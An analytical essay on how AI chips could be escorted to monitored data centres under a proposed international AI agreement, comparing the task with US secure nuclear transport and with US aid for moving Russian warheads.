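# Escorting AI chips to monitored sites: lessons from the secure transport of nuclear weapons and other sensitive cargo

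## Why AI chips might be moved under an agreement, and what an escort does

AI chips are processors designed for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI systems. Other chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia sells mainly to data centres. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, commonly eight H100s to a server, and technicians fit the servers into racks, which are tall metal cabinets with power, cooling and network cabling. A data centre is, roughly, a building full of racks. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 is a single machine that fills a rack and links 72 chips. All of this equipment can be taken apart and moved by lorry, unlike a reactor or a missile silo.

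An international agreement to limit AI development would need some way of knowing where AI chips are and what their owners do with them. One way is to consolidate the chips in a limited number of declared, monitored buildings. Chips now held elsewhere would have to be moved there under escort. States have escorted nuclear warheads, plutonium and other sensitive cargo for decades, so those operations are the obvious place to look for lessons. But no convoy has yet carried AI chips under such an agreement, and any lesson drawn from the nuclear record is an inference. The two cargoes also differ in important ways, including that private companies own most of the chips.

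### The case for bringing chips together

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two broad ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This is the only one of the two that works today. Alternatively, chips could prove their own location remotely, for instance by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. That probably requires better hardware security than chips now have, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for chips is narrow, whereas covert sites may be hard to find and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

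In-person inspection is manageable if the chips are in a few dozen large buildings, but not if they are spread across thousands of university basements and company server rooms.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) took this reasoning furthest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In their view, consolidation is the only feasible option at present, short of physically destroying the world's AI chips. They also see a strategic advantage in concentrating chips, because other states can monitor them more easily and disable them if a government breaks the agreement and races ahead.

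The need to move chips might not last. Scher and colleagues, relying on 2024 estimates by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, think two to five years of development could produce chips that inspectors can monitor remotely. Retrofitting existing chips might take one to two years once their locations are known, but could still require moving them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and prove what the chip had been doing. They hope some existing chips will be recalled to add the device, and those chips would have to be transported unless engineers did the work on site.

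### What the draft agreement requires

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is the most complete published plan for moving chips. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above a fixed size, and monitor large collections of chips. An inspection body, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate this work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

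The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one H100. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory is a "covered chip cluster", and every covered chip cluster belongs in a declared facility. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so they are not covered, but adding a third makes the set a covered chip cluster.

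Under Article V, each party has 120 days from entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate its covered clusters and to submit a register of the chips by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number. A party must tell the Coalition Technical Body about any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, at least 14 days ahead. The body must approve the transfer before it starts, and inspectors must have the chance to observe it. The notice period runs inside the 120-day window, so a party would have to give notice of an initial move by day 106. For transfers between countries, both governments coordinate routing, custody and receipt with the body, which may also require chain-of-custody records.

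Transfers would continue after day 120. The body can ask a party to consolidate its chips into fewer sites. Inspectors would track newly made chips from the factory until their installation in a declared facility. Broken chips count as working ones until someone certifies their destruction, so they would presumably travel under the same rules. A state that withdraws from the agreement must either make its covered clusters permanently inoperable or send them out of its territory. Those shipments look like the hardest in the draft to escort, since they would travel through a state that had just decided to leave the agreement.

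Appendix D describes how states would find and gather the chips in practice. It sorts clusters by size.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding and monitoring | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Usually stay where they are, with monitoring added |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Move to a secured facility |
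| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Move to a secured facility |

The bottom row does not fit Article V, which gives every covered cluster 120 days. The most likely explanation is that the appendix follows a staged version of the plan, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an alternative in their commentary on the article. They warn that staging gives states more chances to hide chips. Scher and colleagues also fitted a curve to data on AI supercomputers and found that a small number of big clusters hold most of the chips, while small clusters make up most of the sites. The discrepancy therefore matters for transport, because most pickups, even if not most of the chips, fall in the part of the timetable where the two texts differ.

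The article and the appendix are more consistent about how close the inspectors get. Article V lets inspectors observe each transfer and lists accompanying the domestic authorities during transfers as one way to monitor consolidation. Under Appendix D, inspectors "accompany all major chip transfers". That sounds like riding along, but there is no definition of "major", so a collection round that picks up 40 chips from each of six laboratories might count as one major transfer or as six minor ones.

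The larger gap is that the draft has no rule on who guards a convoy. The nearest provision sends domestic and international personnel to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone smuggling chips out, but it covers only the buildings. The draft also has no rule on who pays for transport. Members of the Executive Council fund the coalition's regular budget, and the appendix discusses buying chips from their owners or subsidising their electricity, but neither passage mentions lorries, crews or guards.

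All this is still a research institute's proposal. When Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, they wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China had been worried enough to agree to a halt. They offered the text as a goal to build towards, with transparency measures and bilateral commitments coming before consolidation.

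### What one trailer could hold

A lorry trailer loaded with 80 eight-chip H100 servers would carry 640 chips, 40 times the draft's limit of 16. The 80 is a round number for illustration, not a measured load. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the cargo would be worth some $20 million. The largest cluster that Appendix D clearly requires to be moved, just under 1,000 chips, would fit in two such trailers.

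A loss would matter for more than the chips' price, because they could be used for a banned training run. The draft bans any run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, would need about two years to reach that limit. The chips in the trailer have 40 times the computing power, so they would need about 18 days. Scher and colleagues give a figure of 3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. A run of that size would take the chips in the trailer roughly eight weeks.

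These are best-case numbers for whoever has the chips. They would need fast network links between the servers, and the chips alone would draw about 450 kilowatts, which would be hard to do unnoticed in a warehouse. A government would have less trouble supplying the electricity, while a thief who wanted money would more likely sell the servers in small lots. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's stock. By that standard, losing a single trailer of 80 servers matters, and so does losing just three of them, since three are enough to make a covered cluster.

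The definitions also count chips as a networked cluster if they are physically together, even if they aren't wired up. Read literally, this makes a loaded trailer a covered chip cluster outside any declared facility for the whole journey. That is probably an accident of drafting, but it describes the security problem fairly well, because the people on the lorry have to monitor the chips while they are out of range of the cameras at either site.

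### Guarding and observing

An escort here is someone who travels with the cargo as a guard, an observer or both. (In arms control, the word often means the host country's officials who accompany foreign inspectors.) A guard tries to stop an attack or theft, usually carries a weapon, and needs force, communications and the legal right to use them. An observer, who is usually unarmed, watches what happens to the cargo and reports it. This requires an unbroken view of the cargo, a way to send a report that nobody else can block, and an employer with no interest in suppressing it.

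The inspectors in the draft agreement are observers. Nothing in Article V or Appendix D gives them weapons or the power to stop anyone.

Paperwork supports both jobs without replacing either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a chain of custody for advanced chips, which would record who is responsible for each one. If a chip went missing, the blame would fall on its latest recorded holder, so companies would have a reason to look after their chips and pick their hauliers carefully. Random audits would check the records against the actual stock. Aarne and Petrie propose packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it, for shipments between the factories that make their proposed devices.

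An observer on the lorry can report a theft sooner than counts and seals would reveal it, and can usually say what happened. If inspectors only counted the chips at departure, sealed the load, and counted again on arrival, they would learn of a loss only when the lorry arrived or failed to. If 640 chips left and 632 arrived, they would know a server was missing, but not where it went or who took it. An observer also makes it harder to tamper with the hardware on the way, or to swap a working server for a dead one with a copied label. A simple count would catch neither. How much an observer adds depends on who is trying to take the chips.

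### Thieves, insiders and the host state

Outside thieves are the familiar adversary, and recent hijackings of electronics shipments show that the threat is real. Thieves would have buyers for stolen chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls. Conventional measures, such as adding guards and keeping routes more secret, make an attack by thieves less likely to succeed.

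An insider is someone who misuses authorised access to the cargo, such as a driver, a dispatcher who knows the schedule, a warehouse clerk who edits the inventory, or a guard. Adding guards helps less against insiders, since each new guard is another person someone could bribe or threaten. Vetting helps, and so does splitting duties so that no one person can both remove a chip and alter its record. An insider may be working for a government, and Aarne and Petrie propose that background checks at chip factories screen for links to national intelligence agencies.

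In ordinary cargo security, the police and the courts are on the owner's side against the thief. Under an agreement to limit AI, the host state, meaning the state whose territory the cargo crosses, supplies the police but may also have the most to gain if the cargo goes missing. Aarne and Petrie write that the primary attackers to defend against are "the participating states themselves", and Scher and Thiergart likewise treat well-resourced governments as the main threat to verification.

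A large host-state guard force protects the convoy from hijackers but not from the host state itself. It may even make diversion easier, because the guards have guns, radios and the authority to close roads, and they answer to the government that wants the chips. That government could also stage a robbery, report that armed men took a trailer, and open an investigation. If its own officers were the only witnesses, other countries would have no good way to tell whether the chips were stolen or the government had violated the agreement. The main remedy is an observer who answers to someone else. An observer offers little physical protection, since soldiers can hold one at a checkpoint for an hour, but they can't easily do so without the observer's employer finding out.

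An escort does nothing about chips that nobody has declared, and a government bent on cheating might find it simpler never to declare them. Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find such chips. The better that search works, the more of a country's chips end up on the register, and then a cheating government has to take chips that others already know about. It would have to remove them from a monitored building or seize them on the way between two such buildings. During a journey, the buildings' cameras can't see the chips, and the government could plausibly blame their loss on an accident or a robbery.

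It also matters who receives the observer's report. Under the draft, the Executive Council decides whether a party has broken the agreement, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If the lorry vanished in the United States or China, the suspected country would have a seat on the council and could presumably block a finding. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the Coalition Technical Body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments, each of which makes an independent assessment. The other government would therefore receive the observer's report even if the council never acted on it, provided that the observer was on the lorry and had a working communications link.

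## A standing escort force: the US Office of Secure Transportation

The Office of Secure Transportation (OST) is a permanent US force that moves nuclear cargo by road. It is part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy (DOE) that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. OST's agents carry nuclear weapons, weapon components, enriched uranium and plutonium around the contiguous United States, working as both drivers and armed guards. Governments that wanted a standing force to escort AI chips would probably look at OST first, but it has always worked for the government that owns the cargo.

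### From hired carriers to a federal force

The United States was already guarding shipments of nuclear weapon parts before its first nuclear test, Trinity, in 1945. According to NNSA's *Then and Now Secure Transportation*, part of the Trinity bomb went to the test site by lorry, in a metal container inside a wooden crate, under a tarpaulin. Technical couriers, special agents and armed military police accompanied the shipments.

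From 1947, NNSA's predecessors used a mix of commercial and government carriers. According to NNSA, terrorism and other violence around the world in the late 1960s led officials to review how they protected nuclear materials in transit, and new regulations and equipment followed. In 1975 the government set up OST's forerunner, the Transportation and Safeguards Division, in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The division redesigned its vehicles to make them harder to break into, cut back its use of commercial carriers and moved to an entirely federal operation. It became OST in 2002, after two reorganisations.

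NNSA doesn't explain why better-guarded commercial lorries wouldn't have been enough, but one likely reason is legal authority. According to an older NNSA fact sheet, the Atomic Energy Act lets OST's agents carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant, which a haulier's employees could not do. A federal force also puts the driver, the guard and the dispatcher under one employer, which can screen them all to the same standard.

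The choice of road transport was less settled. Four years after the change, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the arrangements in *Need To Review Procedures for Safeguarding Nuclear Weapons in Transit* (1979) and found that nuclear weapons were most vulnerable in transit. The Department of Energy preferred special trailers, the Department of Defense preferred military aircraft, and each had built its security procedures around its preference.

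### One journey

The shipments are classified, so public documents give only an outline of a journey. The cargo travels in an unmarked, heavily modified tractor-trailer, currently the Safeguards Transporter, accompanied by vans carrying more agents. A summary of a briefing for local police, published by NCJRS, the US Justice Department's reference service, describes trailers built to "deter, surprise, and delay adversaries". A trailer that takes a long time to open gives the agents time to fight back and call for help.

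Several agents ride in every vehicle and share the driving, communications and security, as Curtis Johnson, NNSA's lead recruiter of agents, said in FreightWaves' *What's it like hauling nuclear weapons across the country?*. He also acknowledged the "routine and monotonous long hours over the road". According to the fact sheet, convoys keep to 65 miles an hour even where the posted limit is higher, and agents must have the chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours in a stationary bed. NNSA tries to keep convoys off the road in bad weather. If the weather worsens during a journey, a convoy can shelter at a secure facility that planners chose in advance.

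A control centre in Albuquerque, which operates around the clock all year, tracks the convoy's position and status and stays in contact with it throughout the trip. Its staff keep a directory of emergency contacts across the country. OST also briefs federal, tribal, state and local organisations on what its convoys do and how to work with its agents in an emergency. NNSA's *Office of Secure Transportation* describes OST as depending on these organisations for support. It needs their help because a convoy in trouble in rural Texas may be a long way from the nearest OST base.

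The hand-over is the least documented step. The best public evidence comes from *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program and Incident Reporting* (2015), a DOE Office of Inspector General investigation concerning an agent who had signed a form certifying that he had received the listed material. OST officials called the signature an administrative act and said that no one was ever in a position to take physical possession alone. One signature can therefore transfer responsibility on paper while a group keeps physical control. The agent seems to have signed the form when the cargo was collected, and the recipient presumably signs something similar on delivery.

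Most of OST's methods would probably suit a chip convoy, because unmarked lorries, separate escort vehicles, a 24-hour control room and shelters chosen in advance do not depend on the cargo being nuclear. The police liaison would be harder to copy, because OST has had decades to brief American police forces. A chip escort that started work soon after an agreement took effect would meet officers who had never heard of it.

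### Agents, money and vehicles

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Ammunition Within the Office of Secure Transportation* (2007) put the force at approximately 350 federal agents. Mother Jones' *Nuclear Weapons on a Highway Near You* (2012) also gives 350 couriers, at a cost of $250 million a year. The figure of nearly 600 in press coverage from 2010 is compatible with these because it includes trainees and other staff. It comes from an inspector general's letter about alcohol, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Critical Infrastructure Alchohol Abuse*, which refers to about 597 "Agents, Agent Candidates and other personnel".

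The closest figure to a current headcount is in the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request for the year that began on 1 October 2026. The Department requests funding for 506 full-time federal posts, four more than the year before. These include pilots, control-centre staff, counter-drone operators and support staff as well as agents. If agents make up the same share of the staff as they did around 2010, there are about 300, but this is a guess.

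The costs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Item | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | 87.7 | 115.2 | 109.2 |
| Travel, support contracts and other staff costs | 30.4 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| New trailer (Mobile Guardian Transporter) | 103.6 | 130.5 | 195.8 |
| Other vehicles, aircraft and agent equipment | 59.7 | 71.0 | 148.3 |
| Training, safety and security technology | 23.9 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
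| Communications and buildings | 40.1 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Programme management | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Total | 354.2 | 448.8 | 587.1 |

The request is nearly a third higher than the 2026 budget, entirely because of equipment. Salaries and benefits make up less than a fifth of the total, or about $216,000 per post, and the new trailer makes up a third. The Department expects the total to stay between roughly $570 million and $620 million a year until 2031, so it is a useful benchmark for the cost of a standing escort force.

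OST has trouble keeping its agents. The Department reports difficulty hiring fast enough to match turnover, and in 2026 it introduced a 10 percent salary supplement for agents alongside a 3.8 percent rise for law-enforcement officers. OST's salary budget still falls in 2027 because it expects to have more junior agents and fewer experienced ones. The job involves long periods away from home, and agents face mandatory retirement. A chip escort force would probably have the same problem, and it would start with no experienced agents.

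NNSA reports more than 140 million miles of travel since 1975, but neither its public pages nor the budget request gives a yearly number of miles or shipments. The total averages about 2.8 million miles a year over 50 years. NNSA doesn't say whether it counts each convoy's miles once or adds up the miles of every vehicle in it, so the convoys may have traveled a much shorter distance.

The replacement trailer, the Mobile Guardian Transporter, has been slow to arrive. It will be the third generation of secure trailer, according to the Kansas City National Security Campus' *New Mexico Operations partners with Sandia Labs on critical secure transportation mission*. The War Zone's *New Nuke Transporting Tractor Trailer Tested by Launching Another Semi at It* dates the start of development to 2015. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, crashed a first prototype side-on in 2020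 and later crashed a second one head-on. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia conducts next-level test for secure transportation vehicle* describes the second test as the last chance to see how the trailer behaves in a crash before production.

The Department plans to finish the first production trailer in fiscal year 2029, about 14 years after development began. It estimates spending on the project at $1.87 billion up to 2031. The money requested for 2027 would help build two training trailers and the first four operational ones. Until the new trailers enter service, OST has to keep refurbishing the old ones. Its aircraft are ageing too, and the request includes $64 million to replace a Boeing 737 that is about 40 years old.

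A purpose-made secure trailer for chips would not need to protect a nuclear warhead in a crash or fire, so it should be much quicker to design. But nobody will design, test and build one within the 120 days the draft agreement allows for consolidation, so the first convoys would have to use whatever armoured or commercial vehicles were already available.

### Screening the agents

Every agent needs a security clearance, a driving licence, initial training and regular refresher training. The initial course lasts 21 weeks, according to the 2010 letter as quoted in beSpacific's *DOE IG Report on Office Charged With Secure Transport of Nuclear Weapons*. Agents also need certification under the Human Reliability Program, which screens people whose jobs give them access to nuclear weapons, certain nuclear materials or the places that hold them.

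The Human Reliability Program assesses whether a person is currently fit to be near a weapon, whereas a security clearance mostly concerns whether they can be trusted with secrets. Evaluators look for physical illness, mental or personality disorders, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, abuse of legal drugs and anything else that could impair judgement or reliability. Certification has to be renewed, and the programme includes drug and alcohol tests and continuing medical evaluation. Managers who have doubts about an agent can temporarily suspend the certification. The agent must then stop all work involving custody of, or access to, a nuclear explosive, and OST adds the agent to a list of people barred from such work.

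The scheme depends heavily on colleagues and supervisors reporting what they see, since an evaluation can miss what happens between appointments. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Administration and Human Reliability Program Revocations* (2016) confirmed that OST had no deadline for deciding whether to reinstate a suspended agent or permanently revoke the agent's certification. An agent could therefore remain employed by the force indefinitely while barred from its main work.

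For a chip escort, screening of this kind would help against insiders who are drunk, in debt or easily provoked. It would do less to reassure a foreign government, because American officials decide who is reliable by American standards. Chinese inspectors, for example, would get little reassurance from knowing that every guard on an American convoy held an American security clearance.

### What inspectors found

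The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Allegations Relating to Irregularities in the Human Reliability Program* (2010) examined complaints about alcohol abuse and unreported violations. It confirmed 16 alcohol-related incidents from 2007 to 2009 among about 597 agents, candidates and other staff, or about one a year for every 110 people. That doesn't seem extraordinary for a workforce of this size.

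Two of the incidents worried the inspectors more because they happened during missions, while the agents were staying overnight in hotels. According to a news item reproduced in SEJ's *Probe Finds 'Alcohol Incidents' Among DOE Agents on Nuke-Transport Duty*, police arrested one agent for public intoxication in 2007 and briefly detained two more in 2009 after an incident at a bar. Both cases involved police, and it is hard to know how many other drinking incidents did not and so went unrecorded.

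Later evidence suggests that agents did leave some misconduct unreported. The trade reporter Todd Jacobson (2014) described the summary of an unpublished inspection of an OST squad commander, in which the inspector general confirmed seven incidents and wrote of "uncontrolled anger, hostility, and aggression" towards colleagues and people in authority. The following spring, *Investigation reveals troubles in nuclear security force* (Bogardus 2015) described what appears to be the same inspection, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. It covered late-night fights among agents, some of which led to death threats, and several incidents had never been reported to the agents' superiors. A reliability programme can't act on conduct that nobody reports, and these agents would have had to report people with whom they spent long shifts in a vehicle.

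In the most instructive case, on 14 July 2011, an agent insisted on joining a mission although his reliability certification was suspended and he was not qualified on his weapons. Some OST officials knew about the suspension, and one of them asked a superior to stop the agent. The superior let him join but ordered him to stay away from duties that required certification. At the destination, the agent asked to enter another agency's nuclear weapons facility. Its staff let him in, and he signed the receipt for the cargo there.

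OST told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the agent never had unescorted access to the storage area and never took physical possession of anything. Inspectors mainly blamed the agent for disobeying orders, but they also found that several checks had failed. OST's operations centre could not see which agents held a valid certification before a mission, and OST lacked comprehensive written procedures for this kind of assignment. The Department's rules allowed 24 hours to establish whether a security incident had occurred, but the formal inquiry did not begin until 20 July. One official said he had reported the matter to the control centre on 15 July, while managers denied that anyone had told the right people promptly, and inspectors could not determine which account was true. They also found no evidence that NNSA had formally notified the agency whose facility the agent had entered,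 although an OST official believed that someone had mentioned it by telephone.

The agent's name was on the suspension list, and colleagues had objected before he left, but the people at the gate did not know this. They seem to have assumed that anyone who arrived with the convoy was entitled to come in. Staff at a chip facility receiving a mixed crew of drivers, guards and foreign inspectors could easily make the same assumption. The receiving site can avoid this with little effort by getting the current crew list directly from whoever certifies the crew and checking each person against it.

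An early summary of the inspector general's report, quoted by Jacobson (2014) in *DOE IG Criticizes NNSA Secure Transportation Office Over Response to Security Incident*, called the episode a "deliberate example of unauthorized access to nuclear weapons". Some months later, NNSA and a separate complainant questioned the accuracy of parts of the report. The inspector general took it off the website for an internal review, according to the notice on DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program and Incident Reporting* (2014). The version reissued in September 2015 rejected the allegations of sabotage and of a "blatant cover-up" but kept the findings about poor management. That may have been a proper correction, but foreign governments relying on such reports would have had to wait a year for a heavily redacted text.

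More recent findings are milder. *The Office of Secure Transportation's Agent Qualifications for Work Performance and Missions* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2023) concluded that agents met the conditions for their work, helped by pandemic extensions to some deadlines. It also found inconsistencies in the records. One database listed a gas-mask evaluation that the official job analysis did not require and omitted a radio exercise that the analysis did require. A guide for recruits still required them to qualify on a grenade launcher after managers had dropped the requirement.

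Of 57 reliability records that the inspectors sampled, 44 indicated that no drug and alcohol testing had taken place. The Secretary of Energy had suspended testing in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and it resumed for OST's agents in June 2022, so the people guarding nuclear weapons went about two years without one of the programme's main checks. The inspectors mostly criticised the paperwork. The files didn't mention the suspension, so someone reading them later could not have told an authorised gap from a missed test. Managers said they didn't believe the errors had ever put an unqualified agent on a mission, and they now compare the training lists every year.

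A further inquiry in 2023 cleared OST staff of abusing their administrative leave, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE probe finds no fault with nuclear courier's time off practices* (2023). The latest security review on the Department of Energy's public list, dated January 2024, covers OST's Central Command. The list gives the review's title and date but no findings.

### Mock attacks and surprise tests

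Audits of files can show whether agents have done their training, but OST uses force-on-force exercises to test whether they would win a fight. In these exercises, one team plays the attackers and tries to defeat the guards. The budget request also covers computer simulations of combat, vulnerability assessments, and training in driving, shooting, tactics and spotting surveillance.

The Department also sends its own assessors. Their public list has 13 reviews of OST between January 2006 and January 2024. Three are "limited-notice" performance tests, which give the people being tested little warning. Assessors ran one at the Eastern Command in June 2014, one at headquarters in December 2015 and one at the aviation division in July 2017. The list has no reviews between June 2018 and January 2024.

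No results from these tests or from the mock attacks are public. They are reasonably kept secret, because a detailed account of how a mock attack succeeded would help a real attacker. But outsiders therefore can't tell how often the agents win or whether they have improved. States that jointly escorted AI chips could share exercise results with each other in confidence. Each government would then have some evidence of how well the other's guards perform, though it would also learn where those guards were weak.

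### The claim that no cargo has been lost

The Department states in its budget request that OST has had "no loss of cargo and no radiological release on any shipment" since its establishment, which it dates to 1974. NNSA's current web page makes the narrower claim that OST has had no accident that killed anyone or released radioactive material in over 140 million miles, and does not mention theft or loss. An earlier NNSA page, *Secure Transportation*, reported that every shipment had arrived without the "compromise or loss" of any weapon or component. The 2011 incident does not contradict these statements, because it involved an unauthorised person near a weapon, not the loss of one. The Air Force's loss of control over several warheads in 2007 does not contradict them either, because those warheads were not in OST's care.

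All three statements come from the agencies responsible for the cargo. They are probably true, since a missing American warhead would be difficult to hide for decades. The record also puts a rough upper limit on the loss rate. If something has never happened in a given number of independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about three divided by that number. Suppose the average journey is 1,000 miles and the 140 million miles count each convoy once. Then there were 140,000 journeys, and the loss rate is below about one in 47,000 journeys. If the miles instead count each of five vehicles in a convoy separately, there were 28,000 journeys, and the limit is about one in 9,300. The journey length and convoy size are illustrative assumptions.

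Either rate would be excellent for a chip convoy, but it may be weak evidence of how well the guards can stop an attack. The chance of a loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds, and OST's record is evidence only of the product. If one journey in 100,000 faced a serious attack and half of those attacks succeeded, the expected number of losses over 140,000 journeys would be 0.7, and there would still be about an even chance of no losses at all.

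Stolen plutonium is also very hard to sell, and the thief can expect an enormous manhunt. AI chips have ordinary commercial buyers, so a chip convoy would probably face more theft attempts than OST does. The clean record is better evidence about accidents than about theft, because every mile driven carries some risk of an accident. It suggests that careful driving, rested crews and stopping for bad weather work well.

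None of this is evidence about what happens when the government itself wants to divert the cargo. OST has never had to protect nuclear weapons from the United States, which owns them and can move them wherever it likes. If the president sent a convoy to a secret site, the agents would deliver the cargo and OST would record a successful shipment. Under an agreement to limit AI, sending a trailer of chips to a secret site would be a diversion, but the government's statistics would still show no losses.

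Several of the features that protect OST's cargo from thieves would also make it easier for the government to divert the cargo. The lorries are unmarked and the schedules are secret. Only the government's control room knows where the convoy is, and local police have learned to cooperate with the agents rather than question them. Reliability screening would not help, because an agent who followed an order to divert the cargo would be behaving as the programme intends. OST's public documents don't mention foreign observers on its convoys or independent tracking of them.

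## Foreign money, host-state guards: moving Russian nuclear warheads

From 1992 the United States paid for equipment to protect Russian nuclear warheads in transit, and from 2000 it also paid the rail charges for many of the trains that carried them. Russia supplied the trains, the crews and the guards. This split between two rival governments is a useful precedent for the draft agreement on AI chips, which has no rule on who guards a convoy or who pays for it.

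### Why the warheads had to move

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the aid programme, cites an estimate of about 25,000 warheads. Around 14,000 were tactical (short-range weapons for use in battle), and the rest were strategic, for long-range missiles and bombers. Ukraine had 1,980 strategic warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan 1,400 and Belarus 225.

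Russia wanted to be the only nuclear power among the successor states. Its forces had brought the tactical warheads back from the other republics by May 1992, before any American equipment arrived. The strategic warheads took longer, because Russia first had to reach agreement with the new governments, and Ukraine claimed to own the weapons on its soil.

Once in Russia, a warhead usually went to a military storage site and later to a dismantlement plant, normally the one that had built it. Trains then carried its uranium and plutonium to other sites for storage. Russia was also closing warhead storage sites. The Soviet Union had had more than 500, and Russia planned to keep about 100. In 1995 the Russian General Staff expected to send up to 2,000 warheads a year for dismantlement.

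The General Staff's 12th Main Directorate organised and guarded the warhead shipments. Its commander, General Yevgeny Maslin, thought rail transport was the most vulnerable part of the system. A crash followed by a fire could have scattered radioactive material, and by 1995 Maslin was also warning that terrorists might steal a weapon. Thieves had already stolen some naval reactor fuel from storage.

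### Blankets, containers and railcars

The American aid came through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, also called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed a framework agreement in Washington in June 1992, and transport was one of its first subjects. Harahan gives the following quantities and dates.

| Equipment | Agreed | Planned cost | Delivery |
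|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sets of armoured blankets | June 1992 | Up to $5 million | 200 sets in July 1992, 250 more by June 1993 |
| Over 1,000 items of emergency equipment | June 1992 | About $10 million | January 1993 to February 1994 |
| Conversion kits for 100 cargo and 15 guard railcars | August 1992 | Up to $20 million | Fitted January 1994 to April 1996 |
| 150 armoured "super containers" | April 1995 | Not given | By about 1997 |
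| Five mobile emergency kits | 1995 | Not given | From spring 1996 |
| Maintenance of up to 200 railcars | November 1999 | Not given | From January 2000 |

The blankets, made of nylon or Kevlar, gave warhead containers and vehicles extra protection against fire and small-arms bullets. Russia shipped one of its railcars to the Sandia weapons laboratory, where engineers designed a kit of fire detectors, thermal insulation and sensors to fit it. A factory in Tver, north of Moscow, then installed the kits. The super containers could withstand armour-piercing rifle rounds and an 800°C fire, and had sensors to detect unauthorised opening. Russian technicians found during testing that the railcars needed new chains to hold these containers down, so the programme bought those too.

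The emergency equipment included protective suits, radiation detectors and cutting tools for reaching a damaged warhead. The five later kits went to different regions of Russia, because a crash could happen thousands of miles from Moscow.

Aid can arrive quickly when the equipment already exists. The US Army had the first 200 sets of blankets in its European stores, and they reached Russia within weeks of the signing. The railcars took more than three and a half years from agreement to the last installation, although negotiators had settled the terms in only two months. A foreign government could probably supply seals and radios for chip convoys as quickly as the US supplied the blankets.

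By the end of September 2006 the Pentagon had spent over $125 million on the security of Russian warheads in transit, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The money covered containers, railcars and rail charges. The total is about what the US Office of Secure Transportation spends in three and a half months on its 2026 budget, before allowing for inflation, but it leaves out the cost of the guards, whom Russia paid itself. The US Department of Energy had a separate programme for nuclear materials other than warheads, which had supplied nearly 600 improved lorries, railcars and protective outer cases, according to NNSA (2007).

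The Americans did not want to increase the number of warheads Russia could move at once, so they made some of their aid conditional on scrapping old equipment. William Moon, a former manager of the programme, wrote in *Beyond Arms Control* (2020) that Russia agreed to eliminate two old railcars for every new one. Harahan gives a slightly lower ratio, with up to 215 old cars scrapped for up to 115 new heated ones. Inspectors could check the exchange fairly easily because railcars are large and they did not need to see a warhead.

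### Paying for the trains

In August 1998 the rouble collapsed, and the Russian military struggled to pay for its warhead trains. After a year of talks, the US and Russian defence ministries signed an agreement in November 1999 under which the United States would pay Russia's Ministry of Railways to carry warheads to dismantlement plants and permanent storage.

In 2000 the programme paid about $5 million for roughly ten trains carrying 800 warheads, or about $500,000 a train and $6,250 a warhead. In 2002 the 12th Main Directorate planned 66 trains a year for the next five years, and American managers estimated the five-year cost at $120.9 million, including their own contractor, or about $366,000 a train. In 2004 Russia raised the plan to 72 trains a year, and the Americans raised their five-year estimate to $226.2 million, or about $628,000 a train. Part of the increase came from higher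 rail tariffs, which the Russian government set.

Russia ran far fewer trains than it had planned. Scorecards in Moon (2017), *The impact of CTR programs on reducing the threat from nuclear weapons*, show 469 train shipments by February 2010 and 598 by the end of November 2012. Shipments averaged about 46 a year both before and after February 2010.

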